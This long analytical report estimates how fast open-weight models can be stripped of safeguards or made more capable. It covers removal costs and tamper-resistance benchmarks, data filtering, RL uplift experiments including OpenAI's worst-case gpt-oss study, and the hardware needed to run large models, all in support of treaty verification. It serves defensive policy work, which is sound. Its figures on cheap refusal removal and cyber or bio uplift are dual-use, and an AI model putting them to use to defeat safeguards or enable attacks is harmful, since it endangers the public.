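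Those models are now outdated. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as the larger Llama 3 model in the 2024 study, and nobody seems to have published a measured time for removing its safeguards. In that study, removal time rose roughly in proportion to size. The 70-billion-parameter model was about nine times as large as the 8-billion-parameter one and took nine times as long. If that held for K3.1 Pro, removal would take roughly 30 chip-hours and cost about $100. It would take a little over an hour on three eight-chip servers, which is about the least hardware that can hold the compressed version of the model.

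The real figure is probably higher, because fine-tuning takes more memory than running a model, and splitting the work across several servers wastes some of their capacity. Splitting the work also takes skill. The toolkit that Dombrowski and colleagues built in 2025 could not spread its modifications over more than one server, which limited it to models of up to about 300 billion parameters. But even if the job took ten times as long as the estimate, a prepared team would finish it in about half a day.

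In their August 2026 review, Casper and colleagues reach a similar figure for the general case. They write that these attacks may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against models that withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning. A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the computer processes a small batch of examples. They also count thousands of published text models fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards. For many open-weight models, an attacker can therefore skip the fine-tuning and download a version that no longer refuses harmful requests.

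### Defences that claim to resist tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove, and the papers that introduce them typically claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. Casper and colleagues compared those claims with what happened when other people attacked the same defences, and found that outside testers broke the best ones within several hundred fine-tuning steps. Defences that did better tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

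Part of the trouble was that each team chose its own attacks and measure of success. For *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure to test 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of attack. Two of these used only harmless training data, to imitate a business that accidentally damages a model's safeguards while adapting it. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result, since a real attacker would also keep trying.

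Hossain and colleagues scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether a model complied with dangerous requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. They also tested each model's general knowledge and reasoning, and counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on that test. This condition excludes models that agree to everything but are too damaged to be of much use. When the researchers dropped it, one attack on Qwen3-8B produced a model that looked very harmful, but its general score had fallen from 59 to 18 per cent.

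All 21 models failed, with the worst attack on each raising its harmfulness score above 0.74 while leaving its general ability largely intact. Undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90 after their worst attacks. Even harmless training data weakened refusals somewhat.

Five of the 21 models were versions of one Llama 3 model that different researchers had hardened with their own defences and released. Only one, known as TAR, clearly lowered the worst-case score, by 0.12. But the hardening also reduced the model's score on the general test, before any attack, to about 18 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent for the ordinary version. A developer trying to sell or promote a model would hardly accept that loss.

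Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, each to three different models. None held against the full range of attacks.

| Defence | Effect on the undamaged model | Result after malicious attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Varied | Average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model on two of the three models |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | General score on the Llama models fell from 38–46 per cent to 7–9 per cent | Average harmfulness still 0.70 or more |
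| TAR | Large loss in the version its inventors released | Average fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model, with no effect on the other two |

Some of the defences were designed for weaker attackers, so the team also tried a much milder attack and tuned two defences against it. Booster cut the harmfulness score after the mild attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. Against the full-strength attack, every configuration still had a harmfulness score of 0.82 or higher. These defences may be worth having against accidents and half-hearted attempts, but they offer a verification designer no protection against a state or a competent criminal group.

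TamperBench mostly covers models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones that matter most now. Hossain and colleagues tried one attack on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, where it reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 on the 8-billion version, so size alone does not seem to protect a model. TamperBench also tests only defences that make a model refuse, so its results don't cover models that never learned the dangerous material.

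### Keeping the knowledge out

A model cannot provide information it lacks, even if it never refuses a request. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public test of this idea. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). They used ordinary data for one model and, for others, first removed documents related to biological threats.

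Their strongest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a long list, which was about 8 per cent of documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage. A more selective version used a small model to check whether each flagged document was really about the unwanted subjects. That filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, so the extra computing is a weak reason for a developer not to filter.

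O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but draw on knowledge close to the dangerous kind. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on this test, compared with an expected 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

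The filtered models did no better than chance on the version without visible answer options. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple choice, as intended. Circuit breaking, a post-training defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

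The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on text about the subjects the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models were still substantially resistant at the end. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that this is more than ten times as much tampering as the best post-training defences withstand. When they fine-tuned the models on unrelated text instead, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subjects didn't change.

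Filtering failed in some other respects:

- The filtered models could use dangerous information that somebody put in front of them. On 1,000 questions that came with a passage containing the answer, they did well. Circuit breaking blocked this, but not after an attacker had also fine-tuned the model. No combination of defences survived both together.
- Filtering removes knowledge and does little about behaviour. Other teams that filtered out toxic text did not get models that reliably resisted producing it, probably because a model needs no special facts to be abusive or compliant.
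- An attempt to add false information on top of the filtering backfired. Training on deliberately wrong biology often raised the models' scores on the forbidden subjects.

The seriousness of the open-book weakness depends on how much the model adds to the documents themselves. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right document with a search tool can also read it. But Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than laypeople do, and that a model trained on a subject may have the same advantage over one that wasn't. They know of no direct test of this in large models. If the advantage is real, filtering still hinders an attacker even when the documents are online.

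### How far the result carries over to larger models

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and deliberately undertrained. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 per cent on the original test, and none of the models could compete with others of its size. The researchers also stress that their attacks set only a lower limit on what a better attacker might recover.

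Rathi and Radford tested how the effect of filtering training data changes with model size, using models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have any. Their main method removed individual tokens about medicine and kept the rest of each document. The largest model filtered this way did as poorly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents, as in *Deep Ignorance*, was equivalent to a reduction in compute of about 30 times. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering frontier models.

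Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning it took to bring each model's medical knowledge up to that of an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, this took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after a leading unlearning method. After document filtering it took only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. The two studies differ in subject, model size and definition of success, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the more-than-tenfold figure for document filtering now looks less secure. Filtering leaves a larger model further behind on the subject, but Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, in proportion to their pre-training, to recover the knowledge.

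Results in practice have also been mixed. Casper and colleagues cite an evaluation that found data filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They think filtering works for whole fields of science and engineering but less well for narrow topics. They leave open whether it can separate abilities that use the same knowledge, such as attacking and defending computer networks. Results from Kimi K3.1 Pro hint that it may not. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of the model's training, but the model still solved most of the problems on the company's internal cyber test. A model that can write and debug software has probably learned much of what it needs to break into it.

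### Whether attackers run short of data

O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Anyone who can run 100 steps already has the chips, software and skill to run several thousand more, at very little extra cost. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, each roughly equal to one H100 in computing speed. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, that is about $100. The attacks took longer than the "minutes" in Casper and colleagues' estimate, but the cost is close to theirs.

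Good training data may also be harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for the set of about 24,500 documents they used and its test questions. That material was a harmless substitute. Data on an actually dangerous subject could be harder to assemble, because it would take people who understand the subject and are willing to help.

This is a better argument for filtering than the step count, but it has weaknesses. The $200,000 paid for a set of test questions as well as the documents, and an attacker doesn't need the questions. It also paid for creating the collection, but text is as easy to copy as weights, so if anybody publishes a suitable collection, the next attacker can get it for free. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such data affects the results. In their 2026 review, Casper and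 colleagues, several of whom worked on *Deep Ignorance*, say it is still unclear whether data is a meaningful bottleneck.

The barrier also depends on who is attacking. Needing $200,000 would stop most individuals and many small groups. That amount is negligible for a state, and a state weapons programme may already employ the necessary experts. An attacker's resources hardly matter for removing refusals, because the knowledge is already in the model and a small number of examples is enough to make the model provide it.

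Conversion time assumes that the training data has already been collected. Collecting it may take months and may leave traces that an intelligence service could detect, such as the recruitment of specialists. But an inspector who sees only chips will not see this work, and should not count it as extra time when setting a detection deadline.

### What each safeguard adds to conversion time

A designer can use the following figures for a prepared violator who holds the weights.

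| Safeguard | Time it adds | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and account controls | None | None |
| Refusal training | Minutes for small models; roughly an hour to half a day for the largest open-weight ones | No published measurement on the largest models |
| Refusal training with added tamper resistance | Up to about an hour more for small models | Few tests above 8 billion parameters |
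| Filtered pre-training data | More than 17 hours on two chips for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, for the filtered subject only | Behaviour at frontier scale; availability of data |

The figure for added tamper resistance combines two results. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks ran at nearly 600 steps an hour, and outside testers have broken the best post-training defences within several hundred steps. For both kinds of refusal training, the figure is zero whenever a copy with the refusals removed is already online.

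Only filtering might produce a delay long enough to matter to an inspector. In *Deep Ignorance*, the longest attack used about one eighteen-hundredth as much text as pre-training had. The same share of a 10²⁶-FLOP training run would take 100 H100 chips about six and a half days at their theoretical top speed, and considerably longer in practice. The job would also need far more text on the forbidden subject, which may not exist. Rathi and Radford's finding about larger models suggests that the true share would be smaller, but it could be larger, because the attack had not overcome the filtering when it ended. For now, one can say only that filtering could turn a job for a desk-side machine into one for a small data centre.

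Even that benefit is limited, because a developer has to filter the data before pre-training, which does nothing for models that people have already downloaded. Attackers can also avoid a filtered model if Hugging Face has even one unfiltered model of similar ability, and a state with its own laboratory can choose its own training data. A designer should assume that safeguards on weights now in circulation can be removed in less than a day, and that any longer delay is the time needed to teach the model something it does not yet know.

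## Estimate how much capability post-training adds and what it costs

Removing a model's refusals gives access only to the capabilities it already has. A violator may want more, such as a model that is better at breaking into networks than the one it downloaded. Further post-training may add such capability, at a cost of tens to millions of dollars, although the most thorough public attempt gained less than its resources might suggest.

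### What fine-tuning and RL require

Fine-tuning needs examples, such as good answers to chemistry questions, which must come from human experts or a stronger model. It therefore suits abilities that a person or model can already demonstrate. It usually takes little computing because the model trains on each example only a few times.

RL needs tasks and a way to score attempts at them, but nobody has to supply the answers. It suits programming because a computer can run the model's code and check whether it works. It also suits many hacking exercises, in which the model either gets into the practice system or doesn't. Laboratory biology is a poor fit because one attempt may take days of physical work. A trainer can use written questions instead, but a model that gets better at answering them won't necessarily be more useful in the laboratory.

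This method doesn't require the trainer to have answers, but it does require a great many attempts by the model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives unusually full figures for two models, Pro and Flash. Before each adjustment of the weights, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts, and a typical attempt ran to more than 100,000 tokens. For Pro, generating the attempts accounted for 43.8 per cent of the cost, grading them for 12.7 per cent, and adjusting the weights for 43.5 per cent.

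This kind of RL trains a model by comparing better and worse attempts at the same task. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare, and Xiaomi's system discarded such tasks. A trainer therefore needs tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work.

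They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good RL software, the ability to collect specialist training data and a computing budget of, for example, $1 million to $10 million. This attacker could not have built a comparable model from scratch. At the rental price of $3 per chip-hour used earlier, $1 million buys about 330,000 hours on an H100, or two weeks on 1,000 of them. The team played the attacker using the RL system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, so their methods were probably better than those of most real attackers.

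The first aim was to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. A short extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance brought refusals close to zero without lowering the model's score on a general science test.

The second aim was to make the model better at biology and cyberattacks. For biology, the team added specialist material and used RL to train the model to search the web while it worked. For cyberattacks, the team trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition exercises in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

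The researchers compared the result with o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals and also compared the result with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory know-how | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
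| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Lower | Clearly higher, even before the extra training |
| Four outside biology tests by SecureBio, on average | About level | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web search |
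| Professional-level hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Both zero without hints | Not compared |

The training helped a good deal in biology. The published model scored zero on the long questions about threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of about 20 per cent. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to ending refusals and to web search. The model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had made training material for that weakness.

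In cyber, the training raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Web search didn't help either, since the model didn't use it in 74 per cent of cases and got useful information from it in only 4 per cent. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, clumsy use of tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. The team tried several alternatives to RL, and none added more than four percentage points.

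OpenAI was judging its own model, and the results contributed to its decision to publish it. The researchers give reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training material was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, and they did not try extra pre-training on the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. But they also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so gpt-oss's lead over them is probably exaggerated.

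Casper and colleagues' doubt about data filtering in gpt-oss also comes from this study. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets, and gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without that reduction. Halving some of the biology data is much milder than removing all of it, so this result is weak evidence against thorough filtering.

The study shows that in August 2025, expertise and a large budget could make a good open-weight model somewhat better at biology, but not clearly better than the best closed models. One reason is that OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss with extensive RL, so an attacker repeating that step had less to gain.

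### Why a newer model could give a different result

The general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back in cyber now matter less. In 2025 neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. By July 2026 Kimi K3 had completed AISI's simulated network attack, though not reliably. Extra cyber training might do more for a model that can already sustain a long attack, because RL would have more successful attempts to reinforce.

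A small gain also matters more when the starting model is more capable. OpenAI classes a model's biological capability as "High" if the model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It judged o3 to be below that threshold, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that roughly matched o3 was below it too. The same gain would push a model just below the threshold over it. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach dangerous levels.

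The gain may also be larger for someone who starts with a model that has had little RL. In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi began its large RL run after only a short stage of fine-tuning. During the run, scores on DeepSWE, a test of long programming jobs, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 per cent for Pro and from 48.7 to 65.7 per cent for Flash. Scores on Xiaomi's internal cyber test also rose, although only about 4 per cent of the tasks concerned cybersecurity.

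The finished Pro model also did far better on cyber benchmarks than its predecessor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro. It scored 47.9 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 16.6, and 17.8 per cent on ExploitGym, up from 0.2. These gains did not come from RL alone, because Xiaomi also gave the new models a further stage of training on examples of computer work before RL, and afterwards combined skills from several specialised versions. But they show how much capability a well-equipped laboratory can add between two versions when it uses every stage of training.

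A state's own laboratory could start from such an early version, and so could a thief who copied one. Most people have to start from the published model, which has usually already been through RL. A designer using a test like OpenAI's should therefore repeat it for each major release, and also test the earlier version if it might leak.

### What the final run costs

The runs below range from small academic experiments to the training of commercial models. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) and *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) report RL on models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the compute used for a released model for Indian languages. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports a large research run and also gives a figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of the reasoning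 model DeepSeek-R1.

| Run | Chip-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| RL on one 7–8-billion-parameter model (*Context-Aware RL*) | 240–288 (H200) | $720–860 |
| RL on one 4–12-billion-parameter model (*Quagmires*) | Up to 960 (A100) | Under $3,000 |
| RL on the Indian-language model | 763 (H200) | $2,300 |
| Fine-tuning of the same model | About 17,200 (H200) | $52,000 |
| RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 (H800) | $300,000 |
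| Large research run (*The Art of Scaling*) | 100,000 (GB200) | $300,000 or more |
| RL for MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Not given | $0.9 million, reported |
| RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Not given | $2.6 million, reported |

Apart from the two figures Xiaomi reported, the costs assume $3 per chip-hour. That is probably too high for the older A100 and too low for the newer GB200. The chips also differ in speed, so the chip-hours are only roughly comparable.

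The small runs took between two and a half and five days on a single server. A university department could afford any of them, and an individual could afford most. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run would take about eight days on 500 chips. That run used 3.75 per cent as much compute as the model's pre-training, so a violator who starts from a finished pre-trained model skips more than 95 per cent of the compute needed for both stages.

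Fine-tuning can take more compute than RL. For the Indian-language model, it took more than 20 times as many chip-hours. An inspector who looked only for large RL runs could miss a developer who relied on fine-tuning with examples instead.

The bigger runs also show that more spending does not guarantee a larger gain. Xiaomi spent nearly three times as much on Pro as on Flash, but Flash gained 17 points on the programming test and Pro gained 14. Pro is larger and started out better, so it may have had less room to improve.

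### What comes before the final run

Published costs often cover only the run that worked. The figures in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* leave out tests, discarded runs and retries, which can take far more compute than the final run. The experiments in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* used over a million A100-hours, about a thousand times as much as the longest single run. Those in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* used over 400,000 GPU-hours, compared with 100,000 for the largest run. Both projects compared many methods, so someone who wants one working model would need fewer experiments.

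Even experienced developers have trouble with large runs. Hardware faults, network failures and memory shortages interrupted both of Xiaomi's runs. Pro consists of many specialised parts, and a router assigns work among them. In a separate trial, the router changed so much within 20 weight updates that it overloaded some parts and left others nearly idle, so Xiaomi froze it for the main run. A violator attempting its first large run would probably face similar problems.

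The cost of preparing the tasks and data is harder to estimate. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology material took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. For the cyber tasks, they also had to keep the model from looking up the solutions online.

Conversion time leaves all of this out because it assumes the violator has already practised. That is reasonable for a state, which can practise on ordinary programming tasks that no agreement forbids. It is too pessimistic for a small group, which may need months of trial and error before a run that takes three days. But later violators will need less preparation, because Xiaomi has published its RL software and many of its training tasks, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* shows how to predict the result of a large run from smaller ones.

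### Does RL teach a model anything new?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches models new abilities or mainly makes them do reliably what they could already do occasionally. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, calls the question unresolved.

Most of the experiments compare a base model (the model before RL) with the trained version on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts. Its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96 per cent. If RL raises the success rate of a single attempt to 80 per cent, the model is much more useful, but the base model could already solve the problem given enough attempts. A problem that the base model fails hundreds of times and the trained model solves easily is better evidence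 of a new ability.

The best-known sceptical paper is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues. According to the summary in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the RL-trained models did better than the base models when each had only a few attempts, but the base models matched or beat them when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what RL can achieve.

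Later work has supported them in part. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. A short period of RL mostly improved how the model set out its answers, though longer training also modestly improved its reasoning. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that setting the first two tokens of a base model's answer can bring its performance close to that of the version trained with RL. This implies that the base model already had most of the ability.

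In other experiments, RL enabled models to solve problems that had been out of reach. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a base model almost never solved the hardest problems, even in 1,024 attempts, but after RL it solved them reliably within 16. *RL Grokking Recipe* describes a family of programming puzzles that a model never fully solved in 128 attempts. After RL in several stages, it solved the whole family. Both experiments used artificial problems. These give researchers good control over what the model has seen before, but they may not resemble anything an attacker wants to do.

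The two sets of results are compatible if they come from different kinds of task. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in a controlled experiment that RL added new ability only when pre-training had not already covered the task heavily and the training tasks were at the edge of what the model could do. Yue and colleagues had tested mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers well. The second condition fits how RL works, since a model learns nothing from tasks it always fails.

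Long tasks that use tools are the most relevant to cyberattacks, and for these the evidence favours the view that post-training adds new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai and Shao, 2026) found that when a model was trained with RL to use tools, its lead over its base model grew as both were given more attempts. Fine-tuning on matched data instead reduced the number of these tasks the model could solve.

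*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also found that RL raised the limit. To find out why, the researchers compared the trained and base models' choices at identical points in a task. The trained model chose better at only 46.8 per cent of the points in a programming task and 42.8 per cent in a navigation puzzle. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the choice, those figures rose to 67.3 and 65.7 per cent. After such a mistake, the trained model completed the programming task 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 22.9 per cent for the base model. Its advantage shrank, and on some tasks disappeared, when the researchers allowed only a few steps.

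Recovering from mistakes greatly increases a model's chance of completing a long attack. Suppose an attack has 50 steps and the model makes a mistake at 10 per cent of them. If every mistake ends the attack, the model succeeds in 0.9⁵⁰ of its attempts, about one in 200. If it recovers from four mistakes in five, only 2 per cent of steps end the attack, and it succeeds in 0.98⁵⁰ of its attempts, more than one in three. The base model could in principle have made every move in a successful attack, but it would rarely have made them all in the same attempt.

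### What the answer means for conversion time

If RL mainly brings out existing ability, then the weights a violator starts with largely determine how dangerous the final model can be. A government institute could estimate that upper limit by giving the base model many attempts at each test. Conversion would take little time and compute, because the violator would only be making the model more reliable.

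In some cases the violator would not need to train. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional hacking challenges. Someone using their own computers to search public source code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but an intruder on a live network probably could not.

If RL teaches new abilities, tests of the published weights underestimate what a violator can achieve, and the result depends more on how much compute the violator can use. The danger is then greater, but inspectors are more likely to detect the training, because a run that occupies hundreds or thousands of chips for a week or more is easier to find than one that takes three days on a single server.

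The current evidence suggests that the capability gained from post-training varies by threat. Cyberattacks involve long tasks that a computer can often score, and RL seems most likely to add new abilities on tasks like these. Biology tasks are difficult to score automatically, and most of OpenAI's gains there came from ending refusals and adding web search. A designer should therefore allow for larger gains in cyber than OpenAI measured in 2025, especially if the violator has a newer model that has had little cyber training. This conclusion is inferred from results on programming, puzzles and ordinary tool use, because none of the experiments on new abilities used dangerous tasks.

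A model may also gain capability by learning from a stronger one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* cites a finding that this process, called distillation, extends what a model can do because it brings in outside knowledge. But when OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful hacking attempts by a forerunner of o3, the scores did not improve.

### Specialised biology models

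Some models work with proteins or DNA instead of ordinary language and can predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. They are much smaller than leading language models, and their developers usually publish the weights. Some developers leave data about certain viruses out of pre-training to make misuse harder, which raises the question of how quickly somebody else could add it back through further training.

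Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested the effect of leaving virus data out of pre-training in protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins and had little effect on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the withheld data restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost less than $80. By a rough calculation, the fine-tuning used at most 0.4 per cent as much compute as the model's pre-training.

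The cost of recovery rose with model size, from almost nothing for the smallest models. Larger models also needed more text relative to their pre-training, the reverse of what Rathi and Radford found for language models. Computing is no obstacle for biology models of the sizes Maiwald and colleagues tested, but they think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

Their paper also lowers an earlier figure for language models. *Deep Ignorance* gives 17 hours on two chips, which they read as the total for four fine-tuning runs. A single run would then take about 10 chip-hours, or roughly five hours on two chips.

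In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) further trained a published 7-billion-parameter genome model whose developers had left out virus data. They measured how well its predictions about mutations matched laboratory results, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The training took 28.9 hours of H100 time and raised the score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a model trained without filtering. A simpler method that left the weights unchanged reached 0.159 on a similar test, so the model had apparently already learned much of this ability from the permitted data.

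Those scores are still low. Wei and colleagues call the resulting ability modest and say that nobody could readily exploit it for harm. They also found that what the model learned about one group of viruses helped little with more distantly related ones. Maiwald and colleagues similarly found that results depended on data about the particular group, and they suggest that controlling access to such data may be worthwhile. But most of the relevant data for protein models is already public, and they did not count the cost of collecting it.

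For the models in these two studies, a developer's decision to withhold data adds about a day to conversion time. Neither study measured whether a fine-tuned model would help anyone cause harm, and according to Maiwald and colleagues, no test yet connects scores like these to biological risk.

### The routes compared

The times below assume that the chips, data and software are ready. The times for gpt-oss and MiMo-V2.6-Pro are calculated from the budget at $3 per chip-hour, with an assumed number of chips. The skill assessments are judgements based on what each team had to do.

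| Route | Compute | Elapsed time | Skill needed | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many attempts, no training | 64 attempts per task | None before use | Running a model and checking results | A small model solved all 29 problems that it had first got wrong |
| Removing refusals from the largest open-weight models | Roughly 30–300 chip-hours, estimated | An hour to half a day | Fine-tuning across several servers | Access to existing knowledge |
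| Fine-tuning a biology model on withheld data | 12–29 H100-hours | Half a day to just over a day on one chip | Fine-tuning and some biology | Most or all of the lost test performance |
| RL on a 7–8-billion-parameter model | 240–288 H200-hours | 2.5–3 days on four chips | Experience with RL | Depends on the task; in a separate 4-billion-parameter model, success after a mistake rose from 23 to 39 per cent |
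| More RL on gpt-oss | $1 million or more, assumed | About two weeks on 1,000 chips | A leading laboratory's RL team | Biology close to o3; cyber within the margin of error |
| Large RL run on MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $2.6 million | About 12 days on 3,000 chips | A large specialist team | Programming score up from 58.4 to 72.6 per cent |

The first four routes need at most a few servers, so a violator could use them without a large data centre. The danger of the resulting model depends mostly on the model the violator starts with. Only the last two routes need an installation large enough that an inspectorate would have much chance of detecting it, and a violator will need them mainly when the available weights are not yet good enough.

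## Add the time between a working model and harm

A violator who has finished modifying a model still has to load it onto chips and connect it to software that lets it act. Depending on the threat, they may also need skilled people, physical materials and a target. Only the steps that need the finished model add to the time to harm, because the violator can prepare the rest beforehand.

A few harms require no further step once the model works. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. These images are themselves the harm, and a model produces them in moments.

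### The chips needed to run a large model

A chip works quickly only with weights in its own memory, so the size of the weights sets the minimum number of chips. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters takes about 1 terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them, or two ordinary servers, have 1.28 terabytes. That leaves about 280 gigabytes for the intermediate results the model keeps while processing text. A single eight-chip server has 640 gigabytes, which is too little at 8 bits but enough at 4 bits, where the weights take about 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality.

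At the earlier price of $3 per chip-hour, sixteen H100s cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. The weights alone would fill 32 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. A user can instead keep most of the weights in ordinary computer memory, but the model then runs far more slowly. That may be fast enough for a few questions about chemistry, but probably not for a long attack on a network.

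The largest open-weight models no longer fit on sixteen H100s. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion for each token. All 2.8 trillion have to be in memory, because the next token may need a different set. AMD (2026) puts the files at about 1.56 terabytes, so the weights alone fill twenty H100s. Spheron, which rents out chips, describes a working set-up with 32 H100s in four servers, which it advertised at $70.40 an hour in November 2026. One server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips also holds the model, for $53.92 an hour. According to Northflank, another cloud company, Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more, but that is advice for a commercial service, not a minimum.

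Counting chips is therefore a poor way to find people who run such models, since the same model needs 32 chips of one generation and eight of a later one. Some capable models are also much smaller. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3's size as 320 billion parameters. If that is right, the model stored at 8 bits per parameter takes up half the memory of one server with eight H100s.

Measuring compute works no better. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so K3 uses about 208 billion FLOP per token. AISI allows models 100 million tokens for one attempt at its simulated network attack. K3 would use about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for that attempt, one five-millionth of a 10²⁶-FLOP training run.

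Hardware does limit how much a violator can do. One set of chips can work on many tasks at once, but each long task takes up memory and slows down the others. Attacking thousands of networks in the same week requires far more than four servers.

### The software that lets a model act

A language model on its own only produces text. To break into a network, it needs a harness, a program that passes the model's commands to hacking tools, returns the results and keeps the model on task. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models by the cyber threat they pose, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13. With a harness, Sonnet 5 closed a 67-point gap and rivalled Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen has not tested open-weight models with harnesses tuned to them, though it believes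 fully capable combinations already exist.

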